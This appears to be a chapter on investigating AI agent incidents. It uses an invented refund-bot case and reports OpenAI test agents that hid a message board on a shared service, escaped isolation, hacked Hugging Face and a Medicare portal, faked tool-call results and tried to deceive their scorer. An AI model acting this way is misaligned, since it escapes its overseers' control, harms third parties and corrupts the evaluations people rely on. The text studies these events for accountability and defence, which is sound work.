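The harness log uses UTC, but the change history uses local time, which is five hours behind. Somebody edited the prompt at 10:15 local time on Tuesday, which is 15:15 UTC. The log records the refund at 14:20 UTC, 55 minutes before the edit, so the edit can't have caused it, even though the unconverted times make the edit look earlier.

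Ruth also has to match the identifiers that each system uses. The payment company uses a payment reference, the mailbox uses an email address and the harness uses a run number. This customer returned a different kettle in October, so a search by customer name alone could lead Ruth to the wrong refund.

Evidence that has disappeared from one place may survive in another. Outside researchers have rebuilt agents' deleted wiki posts from the wiki's edit history. If a colleague has tidied up the customer's order record since Tuesday, Ruth can still look for the old version in the harness log or a database backup.

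She then looks for other customers who received refunds they hadn't asked for. One search covers refunds where the customer's email never mentions money, and it finds eight mistakes. Another covers refunds where the order record contained a note from staff, and it finds six. Four mistakes appear in both lists, so Ruth has found ten in total. She can estimate the true number from the overlap:

N ≈ (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

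About two mistakes probably remain undetected. This estimate assumes the searches are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and still missed one. An operator who reports that a search found nothing should therefore give the number of transcripts searched, the query, and an estimate of what the query misses.

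### Rival explanations

Ruth suspects a note in the customer's order record. A colleague wrote "refund if he complains again" about a different problem last year. Before settling on that, she lists the alternatives:

| Explanation | What the records should contain | What Ruth finds |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody hid an instruction in the email | Text telling the agent to pay | No such text |
| The harness cut the request for a lid | A context without that sentence | The whole email reached the model |
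| The prompt edit made the agent too generous | An edit before the refund | The edit came 55 minutes later |
| The old note prompted the refund | The note in the context before the refund request | The note is there |
| The model misread the email by itself | The whole email, followed by a refund request | Both are there |

The records rule out the first three explanations but can't separate the last two, because the log would look the same either way.

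### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Even if the note prompted the refund, other things made the mistake possible. Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They divide the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the harness.
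- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the other factors make them more likely. In the lid case, the agent failed to understand that the note was about an old complaint. The note is a contextual factor, and the shop's prompt, which has no instructions for handling notes from staff, is a system factor.

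Each factor suggests a different repair. The shop can't retrain a model it rents, but it can rewrite the prompt or stop the lookup tool from returning old notes. If Ruth had written only "the model misunderstood", the engineer would not have known what to fix.

The framework is less useful for examining the role of the people in charge. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme with four levels, two of which are organisational influences and unsafe supervision. But their own categories describe the agent and its surroundings, with no separate category for an operator who saw a warning and let the run continue. Investigators should add that category, because the operator's decision may be the easiest thing to change.

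### What a replay can show

In a replay, the engineer runs the agent again from the recorded context, connected to dummy tools so that it makes no real payments. The agent may well act differently, because the model's wording is partly random and the model version or a tool's data may have changed since the original run. Even with randomness turned off, the provider's servers may round calculations differently depending on what else they are processing, and one different word early on can change the rest of the run. Other agents that influenced the original run may also be absent.

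If the agent had a 2% chance of paying a particular refund, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of 50 replays would pay it. A replay that fails to reproduce a logged action is therefore weak evidence that the log is wrong.

Repeated replays are more useful because they estimate how often the agent makes the mistake. Say the engineer runs the original context 50 times and gets 12 refunds, or 24%. He then replaces the old note with a harmless one of the same length and gets one refund in 50, or 2%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. If the note never prevents a refund, its share of the responsibility is:

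(0.24 − 0.02) / 0.24 ≈ 92%

So the note very probably caused the refund. The 92% is rough because it depends on a single refund among the runs without the note. It also can't establish what would have happened on Tuesday, because nobody can rerun that exact event.

The engineer can also restart the run from different points. When he restarts from the customer's email, the agent pays the refund in about 24% of replays. Restarting from the order record gives about the same rate, because an agent that starts from the email almost always looks up the order and finds the same note. But when he restarts just after the model wrote "the customer is owed a refund" in its reasoning trace, the agent pays in 96% of replays, so the outcome was nearly settled once the model had written that line.

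Restarting locates the step where the run went wrong, and changing the context identifies what made that step likely. Here the two results differ, and the shop needs the second because it can remove old notes but can't edit the model's reasoning.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

Replaying a run fifty times from every step would take too long if the run has hundreds of steps, and even longer if it involves a group of agents. So researchers have tried asking a model to read a failed run and name the agent and step at fault.

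*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, so an operator who relied on it to find the step would usually have fixed the wrong one.

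Newer models would probably do better, but a real investigation from August 2026 suggests that people still need to check their work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the model missed a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators also say they could not have done the work in the time available without the model.

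### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from the operators' side

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal testing. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. But many shared Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents had been using it since May to leave each other messages.

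OpenAI's technical report gives enough detail to follow what its staff knew at each stage:

| Date (UTC) | What staff saw | What they did | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Unknown | Leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run | Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before |
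| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and responders found an unauthorised user and other changes | Took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials | Agents had caused the outage |
| 6–7 July | A rebuilt Artifactory with the known weakness blocked | Restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
| 11–13 July | No reported alert | Nothing | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
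| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym runs | The same series of tests had led to the intrusion |

By 5 July two groups of staff had noticed the message board, but the people leading the response didn't know it existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is still reviewing how this happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also focuses on the missed signals. If staff had recorded each sighting under the service's name, the response leaders might have learned of it.

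OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the advice of 27 June. Network scanning may have looked like part of the task, since ExploitGym asks agents to break into software. That would make the advice understandable, but responders had also found that the agents were communicating through a service meant for something else. Stopping a test wastes some computing time and delays the results. Even without hindsight, that seems minor compared with a possible loss of control over a shared service.

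However, stopping that run might not have prevented the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs launched on or after 7 July, and they used a new message board and a different route to the internet. A pause would have helped mainly if staff had used it to investigate why agents were communicating at all.

The repair on 5 and 6 July had a similar limit. Responders blocked the weakness they had found and restarted the tests about two days after the alert. OpenAI's event table lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, and a successful one 35 hours later. The failed attempts showed that the new block had stopped those three requests, but also that something was still trying to reach outside addresses.

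On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company has since refined its methods using lessons from this incident. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers hadn't studied.

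### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of days and established the sequence of events, which credentials the intruder had touched and which activity was a decoy.

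Commercial AI models refused to help because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. An operator who plans to use a model for reconstruction should check beforehand that it will process logs like these.

Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not whose it was. It suggested that the agents used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted model with public weights, but the main model was an unreleased research model that a laboratory was testing. When investigators list possible explanations, they should always allow for one that nobody has thought of.

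On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

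The credential match alone didn't prove that the companies were investigating the same event, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places, where an unrelated thief could have found them too. But Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside storage account. Three matching identifiers, one of them belonging to OpenAI, are very hard to explain as a coincidence.

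Companies can make such comparisons without sending each other working keys, by exchanging hashes of them instead.

### What happened to the first message board

OpenAI's accounts appear to disagree about whether the early evidence survived. The technical report says responders preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory service on 5 July. The company's blog post says rebuilding the service cleared the message board as a side effect. Wijk and colleagues repeat OpenAI's assurance that the switch to a new copy erased all the messages.

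These statements are consistent if responders kept the old storage offline and started the new service empty. The agents would then have lost their messages while investigators still had a copy. OpenAI's event table dates the first post on the old board to 17:06 on 12 May, and the report quotes the post, which supports this reading. But OpenAI could have taken the time and text from the transcript of the agent that wrote the post, so this isn't proof.

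METR and Redwood couldn't settle the question because they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. A clear entry in the incident record, such as "old storage copied and kept offline, new service started without its contents", would have prevented the confusion.

### What each investigation could examine

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Events recorded on its own systems | Agent transcripts, training runs, service and network records, and files the agents stored elsewhere | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files from the board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
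| Out of reach | The agents' instructions and reasoning | Hugging Face's own logs, unless Hugging Face shared them | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, and the main model itself |
| Period | The intrusion | April to July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| What it could best establish | What the intruder touched | Which agents did it, and what staff knew | How the agents worked together, and their apparent aims |

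Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the outside investigation's period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed window began on 26 June, but nearly all their transcripts were from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the late-May observation and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's response was also outside the investigation's scope, so the investigators' report is not evidence for OpenAI's account of the 27 June decision.

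Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of their choices in writing the report.

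They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents attacked, but it exaggerates the share of agents that did. After they asked for more, OpenAI supplied a better sample of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any contact with the main board.

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete this larger set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't establish much more than that, since even finding a transcript for every sampled message would be consistent with about 3% missing overall.

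The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The order of events over hours is therefore much more reliable than the order over seconds.

They also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. These were small, obvious tests. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Perhaps OpenAI means that the transcripts accurately recorded the results the model received, even when those results were false. To catch this kind of deception, an investigator has to compare the transcript with a separate record of the commands the computer ran.

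Using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst is another weakness, because agents using that model had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. This supports the October guidance's advice to cross-check findings with a different family of models.

### Why the agents did it

The three investigations also differ on the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later analysis of about 17,600 recovered actions, which concluded that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes agents looking for solutions online.

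Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many believed their tasks were impossible and already had a way to produce the required answers without solving them. They thought the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so they looked for clues about how to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and the attack gained them nothing.

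The outside investigators' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents kept going after they had the answers. Hugging Face couldn't have discovered this from its own logs, since an agent looking for solutions and one looking for clues about the scorer would open many of the same files.

The categories from Ezell and colleagues help to separate the causes:

- **System factors:** OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that this behaviour increased during a training run that contributed to the main model.
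- **Contextual factors:** The agents shared a service, could work for days and often had tasks that no model had ever solved.
- **Cognitive errors:** They misunderstood how the test would score them. Some also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway.
- **Supervision:** Staff saw the message board twice before the restart without grasping what it meant. (This is the extra category that the framework lacks.)

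The evidence on unsolved tasks is striking. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet those accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

That doesn't prove impossible tasks caused the misconduct. Agents work longer on hard tasks, so they have more time to find the board. An altered replay could separate these explanations by giving every agent the same working time, or by letting some report that a task is impossible without losing marks.

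In one useful comparison, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the harness and instructions it uses for its products, and the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't name the model. It also changed the harness and the instructions at the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered. Rare behaviour can still spread in a large group. A hundredth of the 700 agents that joined the attack would be seven, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

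It is still unclear why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, which OpenAI's scheduling records might confirm. OpenAI hasn't explained what the team that saw the message board in late May did next.

It is also unclear whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or which training runs produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine both questions after serious incidents, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In this case, the researchers had six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI still has the model in restricted storage,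 so researchers could still run the tests if the company agrees.

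## Who must be told and who answers for the harm

Ruth told the seller about the double refund and repaid her the same afternoon. No AI law required her to do this or to tell any authority, because the new reporting rules cover only certain sensitive uses of AI and the most capable models. Older laws may still apply. For example, if the shop sells in the EU and its refund agent emails customers' home addresses to strangers, the General Data Protection Regulation usually gives the shop 72 hours to notify a data protection authority. The shop must also tell the customers if the disclosure puts them at high risk.

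### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) sets detailed duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or dispatch ambulances. An interviewing agent like Zara would probably qualify if an employer used it in the EU, but the refund agent wouldn't.

Articles 12, 14 and 19 apply mainly to providers. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can interpret its output, override it and stop it, and it mentions automation bias. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

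Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who can click "approve" but can't pause the agent probably lacks that authority. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

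The provider then has to report the incident to the national authority under Article 73. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or was reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, ten days if someone died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who rewrites a faulty prompt without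 keeping the old version could therefore put the company in breach.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it follows the same timetable.

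A company can follow these articles and still not have a useful log. Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to include prompts, full contexts or reasoning traces, and without them Ruth could not have investigated the refund for the kettle lid. The retention rules also cover only the logs a company controls. A deployer whose vendor hosts the agent may control very few of them, so it needs a contract that gives it access to the rest.

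### What frontier developers must report

Separate rules cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The refund shop does not become one by renting a model.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |
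| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its deadlines match those of Article 73 for deaths and critical infrastructure, and it adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. They keep the documentation for at least five years.

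SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul described the RAISE Act's limit as 72 hours when she signed the law.

These laws set high thresholds. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into a website and injures nobody would probably not count as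 a critical safety incident.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one response plan for all AI safety incidents. Staff determine the cause, scope and impact of each incident, and analyse whether it meets any law's criteria for reporting. Covering all incidents is sensible because an event can deserve investigation without meeting a legal definition. But if an incident meets no legal definition, the company can decide whether to tell anyone outside.

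In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over part of a dormant German wiki to communicate with each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the incident doesn't clearly fit either category.

### Telling the people affected

If a company's agent breaks into someone else's system, none of these AI reporting duties requires the company to tell the system's owner. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend doing so voluntarily in Practice 8 of their October 2026 document. According to the National Law Review, organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if those systems weren't the final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders, and pass on lessons to model developers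 and infrastructure suppliers.

Under Practice 9 of the document that The Vanguard USA describes, organisations should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily send NIST and the NSA information about control incidents and near misses, focusing on what the agent did without authorisation and why. Under Practice 10, they should tell the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate.

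TechRadar advises possible victims to make themselves easy to contact, write notification terms into contracts with agent vendors, and report the intrusion to CISA and the police themselves. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices. But a contract can't help an organisation that has no relationship with the company running the agent. That organisation can only prepare by publishing a security address and making sure someone reads the messages every day.

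### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, two weeks after Reuters reported the wiki incident, OpenAI adopted rules for disclosing such events. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

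- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI publishes within 12 business days.
- A larger investigation takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases involving third parties.

OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations may delay the details. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree. The Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

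The company published six cases with the framework. In one, a model looked for leaked access keys in public code, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't obtain the real ones. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. The earliest case was from October 2025, 11 months before the public heard about it.

Critics had reason to doubt that OpenAI would disclose enough voluntarily. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* repeats Reuters' finding that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki incident and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that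 OpenAI denied claims that its lawyers had discouraged investigation of the wiki incident.

The framework doesn't remove this conflict of interest. OpenAI's staff still choose the track, and an employee's appeal goes to leaders who may be embarrassed by the disclosure. The slowest track also covers the cases where outsiders have the most at stake. OpenAI may have to delay publishing details of an unfixed weakness, but that isn't a reason to delay telling the affected company privately.

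OpenAI says the six reports don't cover all known cases and can't show how often misalignment occurs. It wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### The Medicare portal

When OpenAI published its framework, the Australian Prime Minister's office did not yet know that one of the company's agents had broken into a government website. The agent was an internal model under evaluation, without the usual safeguards of a public product, and its task was to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, it gained access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data.

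Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who still did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, which found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | Services Australia |
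| 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Services Australia's security team, because nobody had read OpenAI's email |
| 11 to 19 September | About eight days | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials |

The lengths of the first two periods are approximate because OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but may have found it earlier.

OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public. In it, OpenAI described how the agent had entered the system and said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. Services Australia's staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Before OpenAI's email, they had no warning of the weakness, which someone else could also have found. The non-public data were statistics, so the harm seems small, but a similar delay with patient records could have been much worse.

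A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the wait. If OpenAI had faced a 15-day limit starting on 12 August, it would have written by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have cut the wait by 26 days. Only faster detection could have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI didn't know about the breach.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI had not contacted ministers because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said OpenAI now monitors training in real time and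 had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Kwon also supported mandatory disclosure. The Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, warns against reporting deadlines that are too short for thorough analysis. A rushed report may name the wrong cause or alarm people needlessly. The EU rules largely address this by allowing an incomplete first report. In August, OpenAI could have told Services Australia when the agent entered, which weakness it used, which logs to save and whom to call, and explained the causes later.

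Early notices also create work for the people who receive them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents. Each has to check its own systems, so a vague warning could waste many people's time.

### Who set the scope, who knew, who could act and who did

Dividing responsibility was fairly simple in the Medicare case, because OpenAI was the provider and deployer and employed the operators. Once other companies put agents to use, several parties may share responsibility. Records help to separate them by answering four questions, shown here for the double refund:

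| Question | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | The scope, its versions and its owner's name | The head of customer service, who set no rule on second attempts |
| Who knew? | Alerts, handover notes and decisions, with times | Nobody on Saturday; on Monday morning Ruth saw the error but not the second payment |
| Who could act? | Permissions, duty roster and change history | The engineer could block second attempts, and Ruth could pause the agent |
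| Who did? | Harness log and payment company's records | The agent requested both refunds, and the harness sent them |

On these facts, the shop should bear the loss. The provider's model reasonably tried again when it got no reply, and the provider couldn't see the seller's balance. The customer made one honest request. Ruth missed a clue, but the shop had given her a trajectory in which the second payment was almost invisible.

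Responsibility would shift if the records showed different facts. If the provider had switched the model behind an alias without the notice its contract required, it might owe the shop some of the money. If the customer had written his email with a hidden instruction to pay twice, he would bear most of the blame. If an operator had ignored a clear alert on Saturday, it would be fair to criticize the operator, but the shop would still have to repay the seller.

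Incident records should list who knew about a problem separately from who had the authority to act on it. At OpenAI, for example, some staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders of the July response did not. The statement "the company knew" would be true but would hide the failure to pass on the warning.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held a deployer responsible for what its AI system told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But it also linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

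Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

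Moffatt had saved a screenshot of the conversation, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A deployer with complete logs would still have owed Moffatt the money, but it might have been able to identify a fault in its supplier's software and seek repayment from the supplier.

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. Still, it would be strange if a company were responsible for a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund but not for an agent's payment to the wrong person.

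### Cruise's incomplete reports

A company with good records can still give an incomplete account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. Staff meant to let officials see the video for themselves, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody pointed it out. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging.

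California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million. It later admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and a hostile attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the company's leaders had set out to deceive them.

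Operators can reduce this risk by having someone who didn't draft the report compare it with the timeline in the incident record. That person marks every event the report omits, and the author either adds it or writes down why it doesn't belong. A reader comparing Cruise's first reports with the video would have noticed immediately that they didn't mention the car dragging the pedestrian 20 feet.

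### The moral crumple zone

Even with a complete account of an incident, people can blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often blame the nearest human when automation fails, though that person may have had little control over the failure. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

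One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a command to close a valve, but the light did not show whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The single confirmation in the trajectory misled Ruth in a similar way.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she had been looking at her phone, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

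The NTSB's findings on Uber support Elish's argument. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, who had to watch a car that usually needed no help. Managers could check videos of drivers at work but rarely did. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision as contributing causes.

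But Vasquez had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. So she had more control than Elish's argument assumes, at least in those few seconds. The legal consequences fit the argument better. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber did bear some cost, since it had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

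The Tempe crash shows that a person can be at fault and still receive too much of the blame. The safety driver chose to look at a phone, but the company is also responsible because it designed a job that people predictably do badly.

The same could happen to someone who reviews AI agents. Suppose the invented company with 85 hours of alerts a day had one reviewer working seven hours a day. If she missed a harmful run, a log that showed only her decisions would make her look careless. The incident record should also include her workload, her training, the evidence on her screen and the name of the manager who set the staffing. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system would have to give her the necessary support.

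### Can honest records be used in court?

The strongest practical argument against such detailed records is that someone may use them in a lawsuit. A note reading "I don't know how often replies get lost" helps the engineer, but a lawyer for the next unpaid seller could use it to argue that the shop knew about the danger and kept the agent running.

Lawyers often respond by limiting what people write. The National Law Review points out that the October document doesn't mention legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of an opponent's hands. It advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. In cybersecurity, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on dozens of interviews, found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to recommend improvements or write a final report. A company that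 follows such advice may protect itself in one lawsuit but leave its engineers without an explanation of the fault.

In the United States, legal privilege generally protects communications, not the underlying facts, so a company can't make a log privileged by sending it to a lawyer. Missing records can also hurt the company. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered. A reasonable compromise is to keep facts, decisions and repairs in the ordinary incident record and discuss legal liability separately with a lawyer.

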